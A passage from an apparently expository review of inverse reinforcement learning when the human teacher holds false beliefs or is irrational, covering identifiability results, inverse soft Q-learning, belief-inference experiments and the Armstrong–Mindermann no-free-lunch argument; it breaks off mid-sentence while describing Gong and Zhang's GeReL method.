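Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people, including members of their own laboratory, playing a simplified version of the game. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of human models, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation, with mixtures of the two in between. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the imitation's share of the mixture grew.

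This makes it more plausible that the pattern holds for the mistakes people actually make. But every mixture moved directly towards the right answer, whereas a researcher trying to improve a human model doesn't know which direction that is. A change that corrects one mistake may introduce another. The learner also had only one unknown number to infer in all these experiments.

### Which errors leave the ranking of policies intact

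The distance between two sets of reward parameters does not reliably predict how differently a robot will behave, according to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes no decisions, even though it changes the parameters greatly. When all the rewards are very small, switching their signs reverses every preference with almost no change in the parameters.

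Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. They prove that in a given environment, two rewards do this exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes:

- multiplying all rewards by a positive number
- adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, for any function φ
- shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, which they call *S′-redistribution*

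A wrong β is the only error that the Boltzmann model always tolerates by this standard, because it causes only the first of these changes. If the teacher's β is 2 and the learner assumes 0.5, the learner eventually infers a reward four times too large, which still ranks every policy correctly. This takes a lot of data, though. With little data, assuming too high a β considerably harmed reward learning in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments.

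Wrong dynamics are different because of S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual outcomes but keeps the expected reward of each action the same under the assumed dynamics. An appendix to the sensitivity paper gives an example on a grid where the teacher believes the ground is slippery, so that trying to go right is equally likely to result in a step right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one teacher gets 3 for a straight step to the right and 0 for a diagonal one, while a second gets −3 for the straight step and 3 for each diagonal. Both expect a reward of 1 from trying to go right, and if the rewards for going left are the same with opposite signs, both teachers behave identically. If the ground is actually firm, every step is straight, so the first teacher should go right and the second should go left.

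A smaller gap between the teacher's beliefs and the real dynamics can also cause errors. Suppose a teacher expects an action to succeed 50% of the time, but it really succeeds 51% of the time. If the teacher gets 1,000 for success and −1,000 for failure, the action seems to be worth 0 but is really worth 20. To a teacher with those rewards reversed, it also seems to be worth 0 but is really worth −20. Skalse and Abate use this effect to prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can lead to an inferred reward with the wrong optimal policy. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so at the sensitivity paper's worst-case error of 0.5, the inferred reward may be no closer to the true one than a reward picked at random.

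A learner that knew the teacher's beliefs exactly could still infer the wrong reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a learner that has the right human model but applies the inferred reward under different dynamics. For any true reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour under the original dynamics but ranks policies in essentially the opposite order under the new ones. A robot that learns from a mistaken teacher is in this position because it has to infer the reward under the dynamics the teacher believes in, then act under the real ones. Even if a learner knew that Anna and Beth both believed in a 10% chance of a fall, it couldn't tell which of them feared the fall and which disliked the edge.

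The sensitivity paper also proves that no human model whose predictions change smoothly with the reward can guarantee a good inference if the teacher's observed behaviour differs even slightly from those predictions. Ordinary sampling error causes such differences, so even a learner with a perfect human model would fail this worst-case test. Failing it is therefore not strong evidence that the inferred reward will be bad in a typical case. A more useful guarantee is possible if the learner considers only a set of likely rewards and the human model is robust within that set. The inferred reward is then probably close to the true one.

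### Allowing for a bounded gap in the dynamics

It is easier to limit how badly the robot performs than to guarantee the right reward. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study an expert who acts in one environment and a learner that acts in another, such as two cars that handle differently. The learner doesn't see the expert's actions, only how often the expert visits each state, and it tries to visit the states equally often. They prove that, compared with learning from an expert in its own environment, the learner loses at most

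γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

where d is the gap between the two sets of dynamics, measured in the same way as Δ. For a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the loss is at most 9. Total rewards in this case lie between −10 and 10, so the guarantee is weak but not empty.

A smaller guarantee is possible here because the learner doesn't need to identify the reward. In this setting, the reward depends only on the state, so a learner that visits the same states as the expert earns the same total. Its only loss is any additional reward it could have earned in its own environment. The result applies only if the learner can match the expert's visits, and Viano and colleagues give a condition for this.

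A learner that matches the expert's state visits too closely also reproduces the expert's accidental failures. In one example, a good action leads to a state worth 1, but in the expert's environment it sometimes fails and leads to a state worth −1. It never fails in the learner's environment. If the expert failed 10% of the time, a standard learner deliberately chooses the bad state 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses 1.8 of a possible 9 in discounted reward.

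Their remedy is to train the learner against an imaginary opponent that takes control a fixed fraction of the time and makes the worst possible move. The learner adjusts the reward until its moves and the opponent's together visit each state as often as the expert did. In the example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time accounts for all the failures, so the learner always chooses the good action and the loss disappears.

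In five simulated grid worlds, the standard learner's performance fell steadily as the gap between the environments grew, while the robust learner performed almost as well as a planner that knew the true reward. The robust learner could do slightly worse than the standard one when the expert's environment had little noise, because it was guarding against a mismatch that was barely present. The main comparison shows the robust method with whichever opponent strength performed best, but a designer would have to choose that strength in advance. Viano and colleagues recommend setting it to half the estimated gap. Their general guarantee for the robust method is looser than the one for the standard method, so most of the evidence for the robust method comes from these simulations.

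None of their experts held a false belief. They planned correctly for environments that differed from the learner's, and their records contained real failures for the opponent to explain. A teacher with a false belief acts in the learner's environment but plans for a different one. The teacher who fears the platform's edge never falls, so her record contains deliberate detours but no failures.

### Why the two results are compatible

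Chan and colleagues measure how much probability the learner gives to the true reward, while Hong and colleagues measure how far its best estimate is from the truth. These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the teacher on the platform believes the chance of a fall is only 0.3%. The learner's estimate of her dislike of edges settles at about 0.3, which is small compared with a path worth 6, so a robot that used this estimate would still take the edge path. The error would shrink if the learner's model of her beliefs improved. But the learner also becomes more certain of its answer with every trip. After 100 trips, her choices are only slightly more likely under an estimate of 0.3 than under the true value of 0. After 10,000, they are more than a million times as likely, and the log loss is far worse than the prior's, although the estimate has not changed.

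Chan and colleagues' learner chose among only 64 widely spaced rewards, so it would probably have chosen the right one despite a bias this small. Its poor results came from stronger biases combined with a high β. Hong and colleagues' bound allows large errors in such cases, because the Boltzmann model describes a strongly biased teacher badly. For the teacher who believes the chance of a fall is 10%, the bound on the squared error in the estimated dislike of edges is about 440, while the actual squared error is about 112.

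Skalse and Abate's worst cases don't contradict the bound either, because they violate its assumption of strong log-concavity, which requires every change in the reward to change the teacher's behaviour. S′-redistribution changes the reward without changing the behaviour, so in that direction the curvature c is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by leaving only one number unknown. A designer can do the same by fixing most of the reward in advance, but the bound then holds only if the fixed parts are right.

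## Estimating the teacher's beliefs from tasks with known goals

Anna and Beth take the same detour for different reasons, and a learner that sees only their choices cannot tell which of them fears a fall. The ambiguity goes away if the learner already knows what each outcome is worth to the teacher. Suppose a researcher gives Anna the job of steering the robot to the door and tells the learner her rewards, under which a safe trip along the edge pays 6 and a fall −100. If she believes the chance of a fall is p, she values the edge path at

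(1 − p) × 6 + p × (−100) = 6 − 106p

She takes the detour, which is worth 2, on 96% of trips. With β = 0.5, the edge path must then be worth −4.6 to her, so the learner infers that her belief p is 0.1.

The estimate of Anna's belief depends on β. If the learner assumed a β of 1, it would estimate that she believes the chance of falling is about 7%. A few trips across the open floor would determine β, because beliefs about falling make no difference there. Her trips there are long 12% of the time, which implies a β of 0.5. When Anna later pursues a goal the learner does not know, the learner can compute the Q-values using her believed 10% chance of falling instead of the real dynamics.

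### Monkeys steering a cursor

Neuroscientists used this idea before reward learning researchers did. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, studied a monkey that moved a computer cursor through a brain-machine interface, which turns the activity of recorded neurons into cursor movement. The researchers knew the monkey's goal because they had chosen the target. They estimated the monkey's internal model of the interface and found that it differed from the real interface and explained the monkey's neural commands significantly better than an accurate model did.

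A longer study with two monkeys, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, shows how this works. The cursor moves according to

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b

where x is its position and velocity, u is the neural activity, and the experimenters set A, B and b. The monkey's internal model has the same form but may have different numbers in it. Visual feedback reaches the monkey's motor cortex 100 to 133 milliseconds late, so the monkey has to predict where the cursor is now. Golub and colleagues assumed that it aims straight at the target from that predicted position, and looked for the numbers that made the neural activity most consistent with this.

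Both monkeys hit nearly every target, usually within a second, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout route. The mismatch between the internal model and the real interface explained about 70% of the cursor errors in one monkey and 59% in the other, even though such errors look like noise. Simulated noise with the same statistics as the recorded activity did not produce this pattern.

The method stopped working when the researchers fitted it to the cursor's movements instead of the activity of tens of neurons. Many different neural commands produce the same cursor movement, so most of what the monkey was trying to do can't be inferred from the movement alone. A learner that watches people should therefore record what they did with the controls as well as where the robot went.

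### Inverse soft Q-learning

The 2013 method worked only for linear movement and quadratic rewards. Reddy and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2018 with *inverse soft Q-learning*, an algorithm that needs only a record of the actions a person chose in each state.

A robot normally learns dynamics from examples of a state, an action and the state that followed. It can't learn a person's beliefs about the dynamics in the same way, because the examples record the state that followed, not the one the person expected. The robot has to infer that expectation from the person's choice of action.

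Reddy and colleagues therefore keep the Boltzmann rule and change what goes into it. The teacher performs several training tasks, numbered i, whose rewards Rᵢ the learner knows. Each task has its own Q-values, Qᵢ, but all of them share one set of internal dynamics, T, which the learner has to find. The first aim is to choose Q-values that make the recorded actions likely, by maximising

Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

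where πᵢ is the Boltzmann policy for Qᵢ, with β set to 1.

With no further condition, the learner could pick whatever numbers fitted the actions best, and they would reveal nothing about beliefs. The Q-values must also be the ones that a person with these rewards and these beliefs would arrive at, which means that they have to satisfy the soft Bellman equations. The amount by which they fail to is the *soft Bellman error*:

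δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

Ideally δ would be zero everywhere. Enforcing that exactly is difficult, so the algorithm turns the condition into a penalty and minimises

−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The constant ρ sets the size of the penalty for a violation. The computer adjusts the Q-values and T together in small steps, so it does not have to re-solve the whole planning problem for each candidate belief. In Anna's case, the first term lowers the Q-value of the edge path towards −4.6. The penalty then raises p towards 0.1, because the rewards are fixed and only a change in p can explain so low a value.

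When positions and speeds vary continuously, there are too many states to check, so Reddy and colleagues apply the penalty only at states and actions that came up when a random player used the real system. They also assume the person expects one definite outcome from each action, which replaces the sum over next states with a single term.

### Why one task is not enough

With only one training task, a learner can explain any behaviour by attributing an absurd belief to the teacher. Suppose a teacher has to reach the top corner of a grid and presses "left". The learner could infer that she thinks every button takes her straight to the corner, which would make all the buttons equally good. This belief predicts random pressing, so if she has consistent habits, the learner can explain them better with an even stranger belief. She would have to think that in each square, only the button she usually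 presses takes her straight to the corner.

Observing the teacher on more tasks rules out the belief that each button always jumps to one particular square. Four such buttons could explain at most four targets from any starting point, so a teacher who heads for dozens of different targets must have a more ordinary idea of what the buttons do.

Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the beliefs that the learner may consider. Under their *action-intent prior*, the teacher may be confused about which action does what, but each action she has in mind works as it does in reality:

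T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_int) f(a_int | s, a)

Here a is the button she presses, a_int is the action she means to take, and f is the probability that she means a_int when she presses a. The learner now has to find only f. Jumps to the target are impossible because no real action produces them.

The restriction suits someone who has mixed up the controls, but it would be a poor choice for Anna, who knows exactly what they do. The kerb prevents falls whatever action she takes, so no mixture of real actions can result in a fall. The prior therefore excludes the belief that explains her behaviour.

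### Doing what the user meant

Once the learner has estimated the teacher's internal dynamics, it can use the estimate to infer rewards in new tasks. Reddy and colleagues do this by running ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL with the estimated dynamics in place of the real ones.

The second use skips the reward altogether. In *internal-to-real dynamics transfer*, the machine works out which next state the user expected from pressing a button, and takes whichever action will really lead there. Formally, for a user's input a_user in state s, it picks the action a that minimises

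KL( T(s′ | s, a_user) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a user presses "left" in the belief that it moves the robot down, the robot moves down.

Transfer corrects errors in how a plan is carried out, but not errors in the plan itself. When Anna steers along the detour, every step has the result she expects, so the machine would take the detour too. To determine that she would prefer the edge path if she knew about the kerb, the machine has to infer her reward and plan again under the real dynamics.

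### Scrambled buttons and a missing inertia

The first tests used simulated users, whose beliefs the researchers could check. Any square in a seven-by-seven grid could be the target, which gave up to 49 training tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. One simulated user confused the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, while another confused them differently from square to square.

The learner recovered the first user's beliefs much more easily than the second's, and its estimates for both users improved with more training tasks. The action-intent prior helped when the confusion was the same everywhere but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from place to place, even though scrambled buttons are the kind of mistake that the prior describes.

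Reddy and colleagues used the same grid, with the uniform confusion, to test reward inference. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward a robot would collect by pursuing it. IRL learned the confused user's rewards accurately when it used the estimated internal dynamics, but not when it used the real dynamics. A variant that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time beat random behaviour but did much worse than estimating beliefs first and then rewards.

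The next simulated user had to push a small mass to a target in a square, using four arrow keys. In reality each key press changes the mass's velocity, and the mass keeps moving until another press slows it down. The user ignored inertia, believing that a press moved the mass directly and that it then stopped. As a result it swung back and forth around the target or shot out of the square. Along each axis, with position x, velocity v and key press u, the model was

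x′ = x + p v + q u

v′ = r v + k u

| Parameter | Real value | Value inferred from the user's actions |
|---|---|---|
| p: how far the current velocity carries the mass | 1 | 1 |
| q: how far a key press moves the mass directly | 0 | 1 |
| r: how much velocity carries over to the next moment | 1 | 0 |
| k: how much a key press changes the velocity | 1 | 0 |

The inferred values match the user's beliefs. With transfer switched on, the user tended to go straight to the target. The test was favourable because the model's four parameters could represent the user's false belief. A real person might hold a belief that no setting of those parameters can represent, such as that inertia depends on how hard they press the key.

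### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander to test whether real people have recoverable beliefs of this sort. The nine possible landing sites were the training tasks. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with transfer, in an order that varied between people.

Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, govern the game's physics. The researchers could run the game under any settings but had no equation for it, so they drew 100 random combinations and had the learner estimate how much weight to give each as a description of players' beliefs. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings. The speed that best explained people's actions was slower than the real one, and at a slower speed the forces on the craft are weaker. This fits how the players flew, since they crashed often and seemed to underestimate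 gravity.

Some people played with assistance first, before the researchers had any data from them, so the assistant used a model fitted to all the earlier participants. The researchers later fitted a separate model to each person's unassisted play and got the same result, so the players seem to have made much the same misjudgement.

Assistance raised the success rate (F(1,11) = 109.58) and lowered the crash rate (F(1,11) = 126.33; both p < 0.0001). Average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. With assistance, people took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, which let them steady the craft with quick bursts of the thrusters.

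This is strong evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that it helped by correcting for a false belief. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier whatever players believed, and the study didn't compare it with an assistant that only slowed the craft. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would also look better suited to a slower game. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The human study also didn't test reward inference, which the researchers tried only with the confused user in the grid.

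### What the 2018 method left out

The beliefs in these experiments were simple. Reddy and colleagues count at most seven dynamics parameters in their continuous tasks (the mass on the square has eight if one counts both axes), and they expected that larger models would need better ways of excluding absurd beliefs. The learner also had to know the real dynamics and the rewards in training. They note that the algorithm can in principle run with unknown rewards, but this usually made the right beliefs too hard to find. Because the rewards must be known, people have to adopt the goal they are given, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase. If a player cares more about flying stylishly than about landing, that preference will look like a false belief about gravity.

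Later researchers have relaxed these conditions one at a time. For example, *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) estimates rewards and beliefs together, starting from a prior about how accurate the expert's model of the world is. Other work deals with the further assumptions that the teacher can see the whole situation and that the teacher's beliefs stay the same.

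### When the teacher cannot see everything

A person may know how a robot moves and still lose track of where it is. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) study this problem in an agent that must catch fireflies in a virtual world. A firefly blinks once and vanishes, and the agent earns a reward if it stops close enough to the spot. The ground has no landmarks, so the agent has to estimate its position from how fast the ground's texture seems to flow past.

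Kwon and colleagues separate the true parameters of the world, φ, from the agent's internal parameters, θ. The agent keeps a probability distribution over its position, updates it according to θ, and takes the action that looks best. The experimenter sees the agent's real position and actions but not the agent's noisy impressions of them.

*Inverse rational control* finds θ in two stages. Before looking at any behaviour, it trains a neural network that takes θ as one of its inputs to act well under every θ in a chosen range. It then searches for the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely. Because the agent's perceptions are hidden, it draws 50 sequences of what the agent might have perceived, improves θ as if they were correct, and repeats with new sequences.

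The method infers the parameters of the agent's own reward, the dynamics it assumes, and the noise in its observations. For the dynamics, the 2019 version of *Inverse Rational Control* estimates the amount of random drift in the agent's position and two gains, which set how strongly the controls affect forward speed and turning. An agent that overestimates its forward gain by 10% thinks it has gone 11 metres after going 10, so it stops about a metre short of a firefly 11 metres away. Random noise would make it overshoot about as often as it stopped short.

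With 500 fireflies and 5 to 15 recorded moments for each, the estimates closely matched the true parameters. However, all the agents were simulated and came from the family that the computer searched. The 2019 version warns that a good fit to real data would not show that an animal belongs to that family. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* applies related reasoning to experiments in which a subject follows a target with a mouse. It uses separate parameters for blurred perception, the effort of moving, an unsteady hand and errors in the subject's internal model, so one parameter no longer has to account for both slips and false beliefs.

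### Beliefs that improve with practice

If a teacher's beliefs change while the learner is watching, an estimate that treats them as fixed may not match any belief the teacher held. Suppose Anna notices the kerb halfway through a series of trips, and her detour rate drops from 96% to 12%. She then takes the detour on 54% of all trips. A learner with the right rewards and the right β would conclude that she always thought the chance of a fall was about 4%, although she didn't believe this before or after she noticed the kerb.

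Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, name fixed internal models as a key assumption of earlier work, including that of Reddy and colleagues. They instead let the internal model change as the person observes what happens. They train a neural network on recordings of people getting used to a robot to learn how the internal model changes, assuming that the person acts by the Boltzmann rule on their current beliefs at each moment. Because a changing belief means a new planning problem at every step, they approximate the dynamics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives the person's policy as a formula but brings back a restriction that Reddy and colleagues had avoided.

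A robot with such a model can also teach people. Tian and colleagues fitted one to data from 12 people who used hand gestures to guide a robot arm that pulled to one side. Ten other people then used the arm with and without teaching. The teaching robot altered their commands to show them how the arm behaved, at first by exaggerating the sideways pull. People's commands were closer to optimal with the teaching robot (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The researchers could not measure beliefs directly, and the participants all had technical backgrounds, but the result suggests that a robot can sometimes reduce the error in a person's belief instead of only allowing for it.

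### Beliefs that decay

Beliefs can also become less accurate over time. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person who knows how the world works but forgets what they have seen, like someone who searches several unlikely places for a lost phone. Zhu and colleagues point out that inverse rational control allows for a wrong internal model but assumes perfect memory.

In their model, an agent stores a history of its observations and actions, and a memory process with a parameter θ corrupts the history at every step. The agent then applies Bayes' rule correctly to the corrupted history and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. Because old memories can change, the agent has to recompute its belief from the whole corrupted history instead of updating its last belief.

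The test used a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward, so the agent has to look at the object and remember it on the way up. At each step, every stored sighting of the object disappears with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, a single sighting survives three steps 22% of the time.

Agents trained with different values of θ behaved in recognisably different ways. With perfect memory, the agent took one step down, saw the object and went straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, it stayed to look at the object more times. At θ = 0.7, it set off, forgot what it had seen, and went back to check. With no memory, it skipped the room and guessed. A reward learner that assumed perfect memory could easily mistake the θ = 0.7 agent's return trips for a preference for being in the room.

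Zhu and colleagues use a *nested particle filter* to infer θ while the agent is still moving. The outer layer holds candidate values of θ, and for each candidate the inner layer holds many simulations of what the agent might now remember. After every move, the filter corrupts each simulated memory a little further, computes the belief that would follow from it, and calculates how likely the move was given that belief. It then gives more weight to the values of θ that made the move more likely. The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the history, whereas for an exact calculation it would grow faster than exponentially.

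θ ranges from 0 to 1, and the average error in its estimate fell by 90% after 45 steps, or a few trips through the maze, and to 0.0087 within 100 steps. In one example where θ was 0.4, the filter's estimate moved back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because both rates of forgetting can lead to the same moves.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the agent of what it had seen (for a small penalty), or tell it where to go (for a larger one). The assistant mostly left agents alone when θ was 0.3 or less, and gave more reminders and directions when θ was between 0.4 and 0.8. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on directions, because the agent would forget a reminder almost at once.

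The experiment had no human participants. The filter was given the maze, the agent's goal and the rule by which memories vanish, and the true θ was always one of its 11 candidate values. Human memory also fails in ways this rule leaves out, such as when someone confidently remembers the wrong object.

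## Inferring beliefs and goals together, and the limits of doing so

A learner that knows neither what a teacher wants nor what she believes can often explain the same behaviour by changing either one. Suppose the teacher on the platform believes that the edge path carries a fall risk of q. Suppose she also dislikes edges by an amount p for each of the path's four tiles, whether or not the robot falls. She then values the edge path at

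(1 − q) × 6 + q × (−100) − 4p = 6 − 106q − 4p

With β = 0.5, her 96% detour rate shows only that this value is −4.6. Every pair with

106q + 4p = 10.6

therefore predicts the same choices. At one end of this line, she believes in a 10% risk and doesn't mind edges. At the other, she knows the robot can't fall and dislikes each edge tile by 2.65. Watching more trips fixes the position of the line more precisely, but gives no information about where on the line she is.

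A different task can separate the two explanations. Suppose foam below the platform changes the reward for a fall from −100 to −10, and everyone agrees on the new value. The edge path is then worth 6 − 16q − 4p to the teacher.

| Believed risk q | Dislike per tile p | Detours when a fall pays −100 | Detours when a fall pays −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 96% | 23% |
| 5% | 1.325 | 96% | 74% |
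| 0% | 2.65 | 96% | 96% |

One trip along the edge in the second task favours the pure false belief over the pure dislike by more than 20 to one. The tasks have to differ enough, though. If the reward for a fall were −90 in the second task, the false belief would predict detours on 94% of trips and the dislike on 96%, and the learner would need several hundred trips to tell them apart.

The second task helps only because the learner assumes that q and β are the same in both. A pessimist might think a fall more likely when more is at stake, so q would differ between the tasks and the learner would have two equations with three unknowns. The same problem arises if the learner doesn't know how bad she thought the original fall would be, since a 5% risk of −206 deters her exactly as much as a 10% risk of −100.

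### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour without some assumptions about how people plan. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes the person's biases, skill and false beliefs. The proof holds even for an observer who knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation.

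For any reward and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Watching a perfect planner in enough environments resolves some other ambiguities in reward learning, but this one may remain, because an unknown planner could do anything in the next environment.

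Acting on a guess could lead to a very large loss. For any policy a machine follows, its loss under a reward R and its loss under the opposite reward, −R, add up to the gap between the best and the worst policy, so at least one of the losses is half that gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from a theorem of this kind by Everitt and colleagues that the observer can never rule out a loss at least half as large as the largest possible loss.

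They also give an example in which two exactly opposite rewards can explain the same action, because each is paired with a different belief. A poker player called Alice has a full house, and her opponent Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens.

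Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would usually be enough to tell the two versions of her apart, but only for an observer who already assumes she is fairly good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how she reaches her decision might also help, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. An observer would still have to know which part of her brain represented which quantity.

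### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together as the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They then describe three absurd pairs that are very simple by this measure:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the teacher on the platform |
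|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and reproduces the observed actions | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and steers by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the rest | She wants to make exactly the moves she makes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the rest | She hates every move she makes and picks it for that reason |

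If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, a program for the pair becomes a program for the behaviour when we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. Adding a few lines to a program for the behaviour produces any of the three absurd pairs, so these are among the simplest pairs that fit. This assumes a programming language in which steps such as "pick the largest" and "reverse the sign" are short.

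Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic pair is more complex because it has to specify how irrational the person is in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner has to include the size of each effect. They add that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. They conclude that a realistic pair contains information that the behaviour does not.

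The weakest step in the argument is a conjecture. The shortest program for everything a person would do might well store the person's beliefs and wants and use them to plan. If so, the absurd pairs would contain the realistic pair, which would be about as short as they are.

A tie would still be a serious problem, because reversing the signs of both the realistic reward and the realistic planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. In the platform example, the reversed pair describes a teacher who wants the robot to fall and never reach the door, but who always chooses what she thinks will serve that goal worst. A robot that pursued the reversed reward would do the most harm it could. This objection doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it seems decisive against using simplicity alone.

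Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. If slow programs count as more complex, the first absurd pair still does well, because it runs about as fast as the behaviour it copies. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three pairs in the table, but a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

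Gong and Zhang (2020) reply in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that these results apply only when the planner itself is unknown. If the learner assumes that the teacher plans sensibly and is unsure only about her beliefs and reward, it cannot choose a planner that ignores the reward. They are right, but the line 106q + 4p = 10.6 arises even when the planner is known, and Gong and Zhang accept that many solutions remain. A learner that allows any belief at all also faces the original problem again, as happened with Reddy and colleagues' single training task.

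Armstrong and Mindermann leave open that the task can be done, but they argue that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these assumptions. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must already share some of them.

### Explicit models of mistaken people

One way to add such assumptions is to specify the mistakes a person might make. Evans and colleagues model an agent with a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, such as which restaurants are open. The agent updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each observation and chooses by the Boltzmann rule. It discounts an outcome d steps away to 1/(1 + kd) of its value, so a large k produces the temptation that draws Alice, the agent in their example, into the donut shop. The learner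 computes a joint posterior over the agent's initial beliefs, its tastes, k, the amount of noise, and whether the agent foresees its own temptations.

In one example, someone walks to a vegetarian café by a long route that passes a noodle shop, which is closed. The walker may have been avoiding a donut shop on the shorter route, or may have wanted noodles without knowing that the noodle shop was closed. In the learner's posterior, a strong belief that the noodle shop is open goes together with a strong liking for noodles. If the walker doubts that it is open, the route gives no information about how much they like noodles. The learner can represent this trade-off between belief and desire but doesn't resolve it.

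Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They asked 31 people to explain Alice's walk and 40 to explain the long route. In both cases, the three explanations people gave most often were also the three the model rated highest, and these included false beliefs. In another test, 50 people saw someone choose a donut shop twice and the café once. The model assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the café, and 54% of participants thought so, give or take 7 points.

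The second result is weak evidence. A share of participants isn't the same quantity as a model's confidence, and 54% is compatible with an even split. Agreement with people also doesn't show that an inference is true, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs other standards. But matching human judgements is a reasonable aim on Armstrong and Mindermann's account, because those judgements contain the normative assumptions that a learner lacks.

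Psychologists use similar models to explain how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, model how an observer infers someone's beliefs and desires together. In a scene like those they study, a student looking for lunch walks past a Korean food truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck there and returns to the Korean one. Most observers would guess that he wanted a third kind of food and thought he might find it round the corner. Richardson, Baker and colleagues, in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, report that this framework explains adults' judgements well. A later version by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, also infers what the person can see.

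The student's path is informative because his belief changes at the corner while his tastes stay the same. Showing the teacher the kerb would likewise distinguish a fear of falling from a dislike of edges, but someone would have to know which belief to correct.

### Estimating rewards and dynamics at once

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, give the learner three unknowns: the teacher's reward R, the dynamics the teacher believes in, T_believed, and the real dynamics, T_real. Their method finds all three by maximising

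Σ [log π(a | s; R, T_believed) + log T_real(s′ | s, a)]

The first term is the probability of the teacher's actions under the Boltzmann rule, and the second is the probability of what happened after each action. The algorithm improves all the estimates together in small steps.

The real dynamics appear only in the second term, so hundreds of trips on the platform without a fall would convince the learner that the robot is safe, but would leave q and p where they were on the line.

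Herman and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiments by assuming that the expert knew the true dynamics, so T_believed and T_real were the same. They simulated a robot that moved as intended 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Estimating the dynamics and the reward together worked better than estimating the dynamics first, especially with few demonstrations, because the expert's avoidance of the forest was evidence about how hard the forest is to cross. This is good evidence that behaviour contains information about dynamics, but it doesn't test whether the method can recover a false belief. Herman and colleagues leave the difference between T_believed and T_real to future work.

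### Ratings from people who misjudge a robot

Gong and Zhang apply joint inference to teachers who really are mistaken. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood. A user who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for sensibly avoiding the living room. Their method, called GeReL, assumes that the user imagines how the robot ought to behave, given the user's own reward and beliefs, and rates its actual behaviour by how well it matches. For a sequence of n actions, the expected rating is

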